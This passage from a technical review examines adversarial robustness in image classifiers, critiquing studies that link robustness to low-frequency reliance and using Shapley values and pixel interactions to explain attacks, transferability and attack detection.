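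They also derive a formal limit on the error, but it is too loose to be useful. For eight bands and $K$ images, the limit is $128\,\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of a marginal contribution. With 200 images, that is about $9\sigma$. The factor of 128 is unnecessary because the weights in the Shapley formula sum to 1. Without it, the typical error is at most $0.07\sigma$, which supports using such a small sample much better than the published limit does.

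The paper describes two limitations. Frequency is only one aspect of robustness, and some attacks succeed by changing low frequencies. The resolution is also coarse, because the computation needed for exact values grows quickly with the number of bands. With 200 images, sixteen bands would take about 13 million runs. Luo and colleagues consider eight bands sufficient. Permutation sampling would allow more bands but introduce some sampling error.

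### What Luo's thesis adds

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a doctoral thesis, reprints the article with minor edits. It keeps the weight of 0.75 and both answers about model size. The new material is in the chapter before it, which concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a small change in its input. Luo proves that for a function $f$ with Fourier transform $\hat f$, under suitable conditions, this constant satisfies

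$$K_f\le\int 2\pi\,\|\zeta\|\,|\hat f(\zeta)|\,d\zeta$$

Here $\zeta$ is a frequency of the network's function, which describes how fast the output varies as the whole image changes. It is not a frequency of the waves inside an image. If a network's output changes abruptly when one broad, slow wave in the image changes, its function has high frequencies even though the image feature is a low-frequency one.

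Luo also claims a bound on how much removing a frequency from an image changes the information a classifier uses. The bound depends on $\hat f$ at that same frequency. It would connect the theory to I-ASIDE, whose payoff measures used information, but the proof doesn't establish the connection because it treats the frequencies of the image and the frequencies of $f$ as the same. The thesis's worked example also satisfies the bound only when the removed frequency range is small enough, a condition missing from the stated result.

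In that chapter's experiments, Luo trained a small convolutional network on versions of CIFAR-10 that kept progressively more of the high frequencies. The largest gradient over 500 validation images, which gives a lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant, tended to rise as the training images gained fine detail. An upper limit on the constant, computed from the network's weights, rose with it. Training on finer detail thus seems to make a network more sensitive to small changes, although the gradients might also grow simply because the network becomes more confident. Luo didn't attack these networks or compute their importance distributions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more sensitive ones would get lower I-ASIDE scores.

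## Does reliance on low frequencies make a network robust?

In most of the comparisons so far, robust networks rely more on low frequencies than standard networks do. But this reliance may be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the reason it works. Testing this requires changing a network's reliance on low frequencies directly and checking whether its robustness changes too.

### Networks guided by the visual cortex

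Shao, Ren and colleagues ran such a test in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026). They used networks trained both to classify photographs and to make their second-to-last layer resemble brain scans of people looking at photographs. These networks become more robust without adversarial training. Earlier work had found that scans from regions later in the visual pathway produce more robust networks. Shao and colleagues compared seven of these networks, one per brain region, with four controls: an ordinary baseline, a network matched to random noise, and two networks matched to scans that belonged to the wrong images.

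They measured reliance with adversarial attacks rather than Shapley values. They attacked each network with PGD at a bound of 4/255, kept the perturbations that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and calculated how much of the perturbations' energy lay in each frequency band. The idea is that an attack of limited size concentrates on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. They give frequencies in cycles per image, and the highest horizontal frequency in their 224-pixel images is 112.

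They then compared each band's share of the energy with robustness across the ten networks other than the baseline. The rank correlation was 0.98 for the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image and 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5. It was −0.81 for the band from 56 to 112 and −0.67 for the band from 7 to 14. The band from 28 to 56 is known as the human channel, because noise there severely impairs people's ability to recognise objects, while noise at other frequencies has little effect.

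These correlations are not fully independent, because the shares of all bands add up to 100%, so a network whose share falls in one band must have a larger share in at least one other. The correlation for the band from 7 to 14 is the weakest evidence of the four, since its p-value of 0.033 would not remain significant after correcting for tests on six bands.

The attack spectrum also measures something different from a Shapley value. In the earlier linear example, the fine component had ten times the weight of the coarse one. An attacker with a fixed amount of energy does the most damage by dividing it in proportion to the squared weights, which puts 99% of it into the fine component. Yet that component received only a sixth of the Shapley credit. A network can therefore rely mostly on high frequencies as measured by its attack spectrum but on low frequencies as measured by Shapley values.

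Because the spectrum comes from attacks, greater robustness could also cause the spectrum to shift towards low frequencies, rather than result from that shift. If some change in training makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies, attacks on it will move towards the lower frequencies, where it is still vulnerable.

### Changing the preference directly

To change a network's preference, Shao and colleagues scrambled part of the spectrum in some of its training images. They kept the size of every Fourier coefficient and replaced the phases outside a chosen band with random ones. A mask $M$, which is 1 inside the band and falls to 0 outside it, blends the original phase $\phi$ with the random phase $\phi_r$:

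$$\phi'=\angle\bigl(M\,e^{i\phi}+(1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\bigr)$$

The scrambled waves are as strong as before, but their crests no longer line up to form edges and shapes. A network can't learn much about the label from them, so it should learn to depend on the intact band. Shao and colleagues scrambled 30% of the training images to create a weak bias toward that band and 50% to create a strong one, and tested the networks on unaltered photographs.

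They trained a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet classes, with five random starts per condition. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength, using PGD with bounds from 1/255 to 7/255. The table gives the results relative to a baseline with no scrambled images.

| Part of the spectrum left intact | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 28 to 56 cycles per image | Lower, especially with the strong bias |
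| Below 3.5 cycles per image | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, one fixed cutoff | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, varying cutoffs | Similar or slightly higher |
| Either 28 to 56 or below 3.5, depending on the image | Lower |
| Everything except 28 to 56 | Lower |
| Everything except below 3.5 | Lower still |

Training networks to prefer the band with the highest correlation thus did not make them more robust. The attack spectra confirmed that the training had increased their sensitivity to this band, as intended. These results are strong evidence that the correlation of 0.98 is not causal. One possible explanation is that brain guidance makes networks learn more stable features that happen to lie in this band, whereas scrambling teaches them to rely on the band without teaching them those features.

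The position of the mask for this band is worth checking before repeating the experiment. The published formula centres the mask at 4.5 octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency. The formula implies counting from 1 cycle per image, which puts the centre at 22.6 cycles, outside the band. Counting from 1.75 cycles puts it at 39.6, exactly the middle of the band, so Shao and colleagues probably used that starting point.

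The case against low frequencies is weaker. Preferring them helped slightly and scrambling them did the most harm, as one would expect if they contribute to robustness. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper shows robustness only in plots and describes it inconsistently. The results section reports slight improvements in some low-frequency networks, but the methods section describes all the biased networks as comparable to the baseline or worse.

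Shao and colleagues argue that the gains were too small for the amount of change. In a separate comparison, they trained two low-frequency networks in the same way as the brain-guided ones. One shifted its sensitivity about twice as far towards low frequencies as the guided networks did, but was no more robust than any of them. The other shifted up to four times as far and only matched the network guided by the region LO. However, LO is second to last in the paper's list of regions along the visual pathway, and robustness tends to rise along that list. If the LO network follows this trend, the second low-frequency network gained much of the robustness that brain guidance can offer. The argument also depends on robustness continuing to rise as the shift grows, but the benefit could level off.

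The strong version with varying cutoffs also altered more of the training images, 80% instead of 50%, because it used four cutoffs with a probability of 0.2 each. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with those of the other strong conditions. The study also lacks a condition that scrambles only the band from 56 to 112 cycles per image, which would have tested the high-frequency hypothesis most directly. The version with one fixed cutoff comes closest, but its mask falls to half strength at about 28 cycles per image and to 6% at 56, so it also scrambles much of the middle band.

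The experiment shows that one can shift a network's frequency preference a long way without making it much more robust. None of these networks had adversarial training, so the results can't explain how adversarial training works.

### Attacks within chosen frequencies

In early experiments, attacks limited to low frequencies often succeeded, which would be unexpected if networks were vulnerable mainly through high frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still describes the evidence as contradictory.

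Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, attacked a standard ImageNet network using only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction. The attack could adjust only 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528, yet it succeeded on every image. The average squared change to a pixel was 2.5 times that of an unrestricted attack, but still tiny, corresponding to about 2 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With only 147 numbers to adjust, the attack still succeeded on 56% of images.

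In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended ones, which suggests that their training had protected them mostly at higher frequencies. They also compared attacks restricted to low, middle, high and random sets with equal numbers of frequencies. Low frequencies worked best, so a smaller search space does not explain their advantage. However, the bound was 16/255, and at that strength people could see the low-frequency patterns. The defences also date from a 2017 competition, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

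On CIFAR-10, limiting the attack to low frequencies weakened it but did not stop it. Against an adversarially trained network, the success rate fell from 54.6% with all 1,024 frequencies to 46.4% with a quarter of them and 26.5% with 16. The network misclassified 12.9% of images without an attack, and the success rates seem to include these errors. If so, the attack with 16 frequencies roughly doubled the error rate.

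Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, attribute such differences to the dataset. They limited attacks to one frequency at a time and compared standard and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better on the standard network and low-frequency attacks on the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, both kinds of network showed much the same pattern across frequencies, and adversarial training improved robustness at every frequency.

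They found a similar difference when they removed frequencies during training. Dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. The Shapley studies used CIFAR-10 for their main comparisons of standard and adversarially trained networks, so the change they found may be typical of small images.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues attacked a standard ImageNet network in frequency bands 15 cycles wide in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (IJCAI 2024). The network's accuracy fell from 73.2% on ordinary images to 17.5% under attacks in the lowest band, and to between 3.0% and 6.8% under attacks in the other bands up to 120 cycles. The lowest band was the hardest to attack, but it also has far fewer waves. The band from 75 to 90 cycles, where accuracy fell to 3.0%, has about eleven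 times as many. The network was therefore vulnerable in all of these bands.

These experiments do not limit attacks exactly to the chosen frequency band. After filtering the gradient, PGD keeps only the sign of each pixel's change, which adds frequencies outside the band. Maiya et al. and Zhang et al. both acknowledge this. Some of the damage from "low-frequency" attacks may therefore come from higher frequencies.

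Studies also use "low" for very different ranges, so two of them can disagree about low frequencies without having tested the same ones. Shao and colleagues' band below 3.5 cycles per image stops at 3% of the highest frequency along one side of the image. Guo and colleagues succeeded on every image with an attack that used frequencies up to about 13%, and Zhang and colleagues' attack on the band below 15 cycles had the same limit. Sharma and colleagues tried several cutoffs and compared individual networks at 43%, which includes much of the band from 28 to 56 cycles.

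### Training on low frequencies alone

Zhang and colleagues also trained new networks on images that contained only one frequency band. These networks reached an accuracy above 50% with each band up to 120 cycles per image. High frequencies therefore carry plenty of information about the label, as the high-frequency hypothesis assumes.

But a network that used only low frequencies was no more robust. When trained on the band below 15, it classified 58.6% of filtered images correctly, and an attack within that band reduced this to 0.3%. The standard network kept 17.5% accuracy under an attack on the same band, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on low frequencies makes networks less robust. The comparison is uneven, because the attack covered all the frequencies the low-frequency network used but only some of those the standard network used. When the attack covered nearly all frequencies,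 the standard network's accuracy fell to 0.1%.

This result also limits what we can infer from the robustness score in I-ASIDE, which treats low frequencies as robust features. Luo and colleagues had found that random noise barely affected a network trained on low frequencies. But little of that noise's energy falls in the band the network uses, whereas an attacker can put all of a perturbation's energy there.

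In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the first layers of several networks with a fixed transform that splits each 8 by 8 block of pixels into waves of different frequencies. Under PGD with a bound of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ten ImageNet classes from 14.4% to 31.4%. They attribute the gain to the network's better use of low frequencies. But the transform also passes on high frequencies, and the change removed several trained layers, so the cause is hard to isolate. They didn't test with AutoAttack, so the new layer may have made PGD less effective without making the network more robust.

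### Trade-offs between corruptions

If adversarial training shifts a network towards low frequencies, it should improve robustness to high-frequency corruptions and reduce robustness to low-frequency ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found roughly this pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made networks more robust to noise and many kinds of blur but less robust to fog and reduced contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.66% for the standard network and 55.29% for the adversarially trained one. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) lists several other studies in which adversarial training left networks vulnerable to low-frequency changes.

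But the contrast result has a simpler explanation. Reducing contrast shrinks every wave by the same factor. The change is largest at low frequencies only because photographs have most of their energy there. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences between pixels, and lower contrast makes all differences smaller. The network could therefore fail on low-contrast images even if it used all frequencies equally.

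Yin and colleagues also found a case that the frequency account doesn't predict. They trained a network with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise but did worse on fog. On the most severe fog, its accuracy was 46.26%, compared with 74.29% for a standard network. Fog and the noise differ in how their waves line up, which a frequency spectrum doesn't record. Likewise, a Shapley value for a whole band doesn't show which patterns in that band the network uses.

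### What remains of the high-frequency hypothesis

The part of the hypothesis about information is well supported. High frequencies carry information about the label, and standard networks are sensitive to them. On CIFAR-10, there is also good evidence that attacks on standard networks do much of their damage at high frequencies and that adversarial training reduces this damage.

The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that networks are vulnerable because they use high frequencies. Low-frequency attacks work on standard ImageNet networks, and a network trained without high frequencies is still easy to attack. A preference for low frequencies may contribute somewhat to robustness, but the experiments give little reason to think it is the main cause. The correlation between classes in the 2022 study can't settle this either, because the study didn't change the networks' use of frequencies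 to test whether their robustness changed too.

### What a test with Shapley values would require

Shao and colleagues' experiment could be repeated with Shapley values as the measure of reliance. The players could be the experiment's six frequency bands, with the highest band extended to include the corners of the spectrum so that the bands make up the whole image. Six players form 64 coalitions, so exact values for all 2,500 validation images would take 160,000 runs of each network, a small part of the computation needed to train it.

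A test would first compute these values for standard and adversarially trained networks, then train standard networks with scrambled images until their shares of the total matched those of the adversarially trained ones. The shares should match because Shao and colleagues produced much larger shifts than those in the brain-guided networks, which made the gains hard to compare. The networks should also have similar accuracy on ordinary images. A control group would need the same amount of scrambling in randomly chosen bands, since damaging the training images could itself affect robustness. The 2022 study's training method, CSA, lacked a comparable control.

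The choice of baseline can bias a comparison between a network trained on scrambled images and one that wasn't. If absent bands are replaced with scrambled waves, the hybrid images will resemble only the first network's training data. The two networks could then get different Shapley values even if they use ordinary photographs in the same way. Setting absent bands to zero, or taking them from another photograph, would avoid this bias, and the conclusion should hold for both methods.

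Even if the matched networks were no more robust, a shift towards low frequencies might still be necessary for adversarial training to work. One could test this by running adversarial training with a penalty that keeps each band's share of the Shapley values close to its share in a standard network. If this network withstood AutoAttack as well as an ordinary adversarially trained one, the shift would be a side effect. If it lost most of its robustness, the shift would probably be part of the cause, provided that the same penalty with other target shares reduced robustness less.

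## Interactions between pixels under adversarial attack

A Shapley value gives each player a single number, which doesn't show how much the player's contribution depends on the other players. Suppose one network adds 0.5 to its score for each of two image patches, while another gives a score of 1 if both patches are present and 0 otherwise. Each patch has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both networks. But an attacker who spoils one patch halves the first network's score and reduces the second's to 0. Researchers led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have therefore studied attacks in terms of the interactions between players.

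### Pairwise interactions and their order

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined the Shapley interaction index in 1999. For players $i$ and $j$, it is the Shapley value that $i$ would have if $j$ were always present, minus the value it would have if $j$ were always absent. To calculate it, one takes a set $S$ of other players and measures what the pair adds jointly beyond what its members add separately:

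$$\Delta v(i,j,S)=\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S)\bigr]-\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]-\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The order of an interaction, $m$, is the number of players in $S$. Averaging $\Delta v$ over all sets of size $m$ gives the interaction of order $m$, and averaging over all orders gives the index:

$$I^{(m)}(i,j)=\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\bigl[\Delta v(i,j,S)\bigr],\qquad I(i,j)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m=0}^{n-2}I^{(m)}(i,j)$$

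The game with three frequency bands, L, M and H, has only two orders, because each pair leaves one other band.

| Pair | Order 0 (third band absent) | Order 1 (third band present) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and H | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| L and M | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| M and H | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

For L and H with M present, the interaction is $(0.9-0.2)-(0.7-0.2)-(0.2-0.2)=0.2$. The interactions also account for the difference between the total score and the sum of the bands' separate scores. With a weight of 2/3 for order 0 and 1/3 for order 1, the interactions contribute 0.2. The separate scores add up to 0.7, so the total is 0.9.

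High-order interactions are easy to misread because a pair's interaction includes the effect of every group that contains the pair and whose other members are in $S$. For example, L and H add 0.1 as a pair and another 0.1 as part of the trio, and their order-1 interaction contains both amounts. Game theorists call these group effects Harsanyi interactions, and some networks have a structure that yields them exactly. Suppose ten of an image's 256 patches matter only as a complete group. Two of them then interact only if $S$ contains the other eight, which is true of about 0.4% of the sets that contain half of the other patches, but 66% of those that contain 95%. The effect of a small group can therefore appear mainly at high orders, although Zhang and colleagues describe high-order interactions as collaborations among most of the pixels.

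The order of an interaction is the number of other players present, whatever frequencies they contain, so it is different from spatial frequency. The same two patches have an interaction at every order, and each patch contains both coarse and fine structure. In the table, the low and high frequency bands interact at both orders. An attack that changes high-order interactions therefore doesn't necessarily change high frequencies.

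### Which orders an attack changes

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared interactions in ordinary and attacked images. The players were the cells of a 16 by 16 grid over the image, and the researchers replaced absent cells with average values from other images. The payoff was the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. For each order, they drew 200 pairs of cells and 100 random sets $S$ for each pair. Each set requires four runs of the network, so one order requires 80,000 runs per image.

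The researchers tested six convolutional networks on ImageNet, including ResNet-18 and VGG-16, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They also tested PointNet++, which classifies three-dimensional shapes. They used PGD attacks with a bound of 32/255 and adjusted them to have a similar effect on every image. For ordinary misclassification attacks, this meant lowering the correct class's logit by about 8.

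The attacks mainly reduced high-order interactions. In the standard ResNet-18, the average interaction of order $0.95n$ fell from 0.01 to −0.059, while those below $0.5n$ fell only a little. High-order interactions rose for the attacker's target class. The pattern was similar when absent cells were set to zero, and in a ResNet-50 trained with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise.

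The table shows the change at several orders as a share of the total change over the eleven orders measured. The last two columns show each share multiplied by the order's weight in the network's output, $n-1-m$, and scaled so that the value at $0.5n$ is 1.

| Order | Share, standard ResNet-18 | Share, adversarially trained | Weighted, standard | Weighted, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
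| $0.1n$ | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| $0.3n$ | 0.008 | 0.055 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| $0.5n$ | 0.021 | 0.095 | 1 | 1 |
| $0.7n$ | 0.066 | 0.100 | 1.9 | 0.63 |
| $0.9n$ | 0.219 | 0.144 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| $0.95n$ | 0.383 | 0.160 | 1.7 | 0.16 |

High-order interactions have little weight in the output. Before weighting, the change in the standard network's interactions is 18 times as large at order $0.95n$ as at $0.5n$, but its effect on the output is only 1.7 times as large. Even after weighting, attacks on the standard network acted mostly through the upper orders, while those on the adversarially trained network acted mostly through the middle orders. However, Ren and colleagues matched the attacks by effect, so the adversarially trained network probably needed larger perturbations, which may explain some of the difference.

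### What the average interaction measures

The average over all pairs has a simpler meaning than its definition suggests. Let $V(k)$ be the network's average output when $k$ randomly chosen cells are present. Ren and colleagues prove, in their supplementary material, a relation between Shapley values and interactions of successive orders. Averaging it over all players gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\bigl[I^{(m)}(i,j)\bigr]=V(m+2)-2V(m+1)+V(m)$$

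This is the curvature of the line that plots the network's output as the image is revealed one cell at a time. A strongly negative value near $0.95n$ means that the line bends downwards as the last cells appear. In an attacked image, the output may still support the right class while some cells are missing, but not once the whole perturbation is in place. The main result may therefore show that masking part of the image weakens attacks. It doesn't identify any pattern that pixels form together.

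The published ResNet-18 changes, combined with their weights, also imply that the attack lowered the log-probability by about 130, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 8 in the logit. This may be because the sampled pairs lay close together. A later study from another university, which copied its sampling from Zhang's group, drew the second patch from within two patches of the first. Such pairs make up less than a tenth of all pairs, and if only they interacted, the total would be about 12. The 2021 paper describes the pairs only as random, so anyone repeating the work should first find out how they were sampled.

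Ren and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why high orders are sensitive. They replace the payoff with the uncertainty about the label and prove that an interaction then equals the information that two cells share about the label, given the cells in $S$. At high orders, $S$ contains more perturbed cells, so they expect the interaction to change more. This last step is informal, since a larger set of perturbed cells need not have a larger effect.

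### Why adversarial training might help

To explain the adversarially trained networks, Ren and colleagues measured whether a pair of cells has a consistent effect in different contexts:

$$D^{(m)}=\mathbb{E}_{x,i,j}\left[\frac{\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\Delta v(i,j,S)\bigr|}{\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\bigl|\Delta v(i,j,S)\bigr|}\right]$$

The score is 1 if a pair always helps or always harms the correct class, and near 0 if its positive and negative effects cancel. Adversarially trained networks scored higher than standard ones, especially at low orders. Ren and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions in adversarially trained networks are more specific to one class, which would make it hard for an attacker to assemble a bicycle from local features that clearly belong to a peacock. They also argue that adversarial training teaches networks local shapes, whereas earlier researchers had thought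 it taught the shape of the whole object.

The score doesn't test this explanation directly, because it measures a pair's consistency for a single class and not whether the same pair supports other classes. It is also always 1 at order 0, where the only possible context is the empty set. With 100 sampled contexts, purely random, normally distributed effects would still score about 0.1. These biases affect both networks in the same way at a given order, so the difference between the networks may be real, but comparisons across orders are unreliable.

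### Reinterpreting existing defences

Ren and colleagues use the same account to explain several earlier findings about attacks and defences. For example, one method detects attacked images by deleting a single pixel from the full image and recording the change in output. Ren and colleagues prove that this change includes interactions of every order, whereas a pixel's contribution measured with fewer other pixels present leaves out the highest order. If attacks change the highest orders most, deleting a pixel from the full image should detect attacks well.

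With the adversarially trained ResNet-18, altering attacked images to restore the correct answer also moved them closer to the originals, reducing the average distance from 18.69 to 11.45. With the standard network, the distance grew from 9.72 to 13.57. Ren and colleagues attribute the recovery to the robust network's reliance on low-order interactions. But its attacked images started almost twice as far from the originals, which left more room for the distance to shrink.

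They also reduced images to fewer independent row and column patterns, because this removes the finer patterns that an earlier study had linked to attacks. The reduction restored many of the high-order interactions in attacked images. They take this as evidence that interactions explain the earlier result.

The last defence is cutout, which hides a square of each training image. Ren and colleagues derive that deleting a fraction $\alpha$ of the pixels at random removes the interactions above roughly order $(1-\alpha)n$. They then deleted pixels from attacked images and counted how many of the images the standard ResNet-18 classified correctly. Removing 10% of the pixels corrected 19.62% of the images, and removing 30% corrected 44.14%. Hiding a square that covered 25% of the image corrected only 7.12%. They conclude that removing high-order interactions is a more basic form of defence than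 cutout.

There is a more ordinary explanation for the difference. They filled each deleted pixel with the average of its surroundings, which smooths out fine perturbations all over the image, while the square leaves the rest of the image untouched. They also stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, so many images may have been only just misclassified. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, hiding the square corrected the classification of 23.92% of the images and randomly deleting 20% of the pixels corrected 33.78%, a much smaller gap. They trained no network with either method, so the experiment can't show why cutout helps during training.

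Ren and colleagues also claim that interactions explain attacks better than frequency does. They compared how clearly each measure separates ordinary from attacked images, and interactions did better. But the comparison gives interactions an advantage, because they are computed from the network's output for the correct class, which every successful attack lowers, while the frequency measure uses only the image.

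### Results from another group

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, tested the idea on 50 ImageNet images, with the same grid and number of samples as the 2021 study. They used the log-odds of the correct class as the payoff and recorded the distribution of $\Delta v$, including its sign, for each order.

In ResNet-18, attacks made interactions of order about $0.8n$ and above strongly negative, which agrees with the 2021 study. In Swin-T, a vision transformer, the interactions shifted only slightly. Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Swin-T is more robust, but its advantage was small. At a bound of 1/255, attacks succeeded on 93.7% of images for Swin-T and 99.6% for ResNet-18. At 16/255, the bound used when measuring interactions, they succeeded on every image for both models. A large shift in high-order interactions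 therefore doesn't seem necessary for a successful attack, although medians from 50 images could miss a shift concentrated in a few pairs.

Corruptions had a different effect. When fog made the networks misclassify images, interactions weakened at low orders and strengthened moderately at high ones. Gaussian noise had a similar effect in three of the four networks. Yet Yin and colleagues found in their frequency tests that adversarial training usually helps against noise and harms performance in fog. The order of interactions doesn't seem to explain that difference.

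### Training networks to favour certain orders

To show whether high-order interactions make a network vulnerable, researchers have to change how the network uses them. Comparing interactions before and after an attack can't show this. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) made such a change in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* by adding a penalty or reward for certain orders during training. Zhang also co-wrote this study.

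Deng and colleagues first found that networks for images, text, three-dimensional shapes and tabular data all have strong interactions at low and high orders and weaker ones in the middle. They attribute this to the far greater number of possible medium-sized contexts. The training signals from these contexts point in many directions and largely cancel, so the network learns little from them. The theory matched the measurements only after they assumed far fewer players than the inputs really have.

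They then attacked small networks for tabular data that favoured different orders, using the Census and Commercial datasets. The table gives accuracy under PGD in percent, and 5 and 8 refer to the networks' layers.

| Network | Census, 5 | Census, 8 | Commercial, 5 | Commercial, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours low orders | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Ordinary training | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
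| Favours middle orders | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| Favours high orders | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

This is better evidence for a causal role than the 2021 comparison. Networks that favoured high orders did worst in all four tests, and suppressing high orders gave gains of about 3 to 5 points. But networks that favoured low orders also fitted their training data less closely, and reduced overfitting could itself improve robustness. The penalty meant to suppress high orders also applies to every lower order. Its weight peaks at $0.7n$ and is only about a sixth as large around $0.95n$, where the 2021 study found the largest change.

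Deng and colleagues tested robustness only with PGD attacks, which may overstate the gains. They trained image networks in the same way to study overfitting and sensitivity to shape, but tested robustness only on tabular data, so their experiment does not show whether the result holds for images.

### Attacks that transfer to other networks

An attack made on one network often fools another, which researchers call transfer. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) links transfer to interactions inside the perturbation. The players are parts of the perturbation, and removing a part restores the original pixels there. This avoids most of the baseline problem, because every resulting image differs only slightly from a real photograph. The payoff is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct one, so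 it rises as the attack works better.

Wang and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two DenseNets, and tested the perturbations on networks of the other type. They varied the attack settings while keeping the perturbation size fixed. Settings that produced larger average interactions gave perturbations that transferred less well. Each data point was an average over all images for one setting, so the correlation doesn't show that interactions predict which images' perturbations will transfer.

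They also derived a shortcut for the average interaction. With $\Omega$ as the set of all $n$ parts, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}]=\frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[v(\Omega)-v(\Omega\setminus\{i\})-v(\{i\})+v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The average interaction depends only on what a part of the attack adds when all the others are present and what it adds alone. It is low when each part does damage by itself and none is indispensable. Such an attack is more likely to fool a second network that responds to only some of the parts.

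Penalising interactions while creating the perturbation improved transfer considerably. With a ResNet-34 as the source and a bound of 16/255, the success rate on VGG-16 rose from 66.6% to 85.4%. On three adversarially trained networks, success rates rose from 5.4–10.5% to 14.7–29.8%. When the source was a group of three networks, the success rate on one of those three fell from 99.9% to 94.1%. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that strong interactions are a sign of overfitting to the source.

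Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, extended the argument to twelve methods with different motivations. Some average gradients over noisy copies of an image, for example, while others disturb a network's intermediate features. Zhang and colleagues give proofs that all twelve reduce interactions. They also found that some methods contain steps that occasionally increase interactions, and that removing those steps usually improved transfer further.

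They call the reduction in interactions the "essential reason" for better transfer, but this shared property could be a side effect. Anything that makes a perturbation less specific to its source could both lower the interactions and improve transfer. The penalty experiment is stronger evidence because it targets interactions directly, but it also changes the perturbation in other ways. One could separate the explanations by comparing perturbations that are equally effective on the source and equally redundant but differ in their interactions. Judging by the shortcut, this would be difficult because the average interaction is itself close to a measure of redundancy.

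Sumiyasu and colleagues found that the relationship between interactions and transferability depended on the source network. At each order, they split attacked images into halves by the strength of their average interaction. Images with higher values at high orders transferred better when attacked on ResNet-18 but worse when attacked on Swin-T. Sumiyasu and colleagues' payoff falls as an attack succeeds, whereas Wang and colleagues' payoff rises. After allowing for this reversal, the ResNet-18 result has the same direction as the earlier correlation, and the Swin-T result has the opposite direction. But the players in Sumiyasu and colleagues' study were image patches, and each half contained only about 25 images, so this isn't a direct test of the earlier claim.

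## Shapley values of hidden units: detecting attacks and repairing networks

The players in the games so far were parts of the input, but they can also be units inside the network, either the neurons of one layer or the filters (sliding grids of weights) of a convolutional network. To make a unit absent, one holds its output at a reference value and runs the rest of the network as usual. Researchers have used the resulting Shapley values to recognise attacked images and to choose which units to change in a vulnerable network.

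### SHAP signatures

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) starts from an idea close to the high-frequency hypothesis. A network uses some features that small changes to an image barely affect and others that such changes can alter completely. An attack should act mainly through the fragile features, so an attacked image should give an unusual pattern of credit among the network's units. Fidel and colleagues trained a second network to detect attacks from that pattern.

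The players are the neurons in the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that works backwards through the layers, gives each neuron one value for each class, and together these values form the image's signature. The detector takes the signature as input, passes it through three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 16 neurons, and outputs a score for how likely the image is to be adversarial.

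Fidel and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The attacks included single-step FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which treats the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, and the researchers kept only successful attempts in their dataset.

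| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 64 | 128 |
| Values in a signature | 640 | 1,280 |
| Training examples, normal and adversarial | 19,463 and 10,134 | 27,239 and 26,500 |
| Test examples, normal and adversarial | 9,339 and 7,995 | 9,910 and 9,679 |
| AUC, attack types included in training | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| AUC, attack types absent from training | 0.965 | 0.973 |

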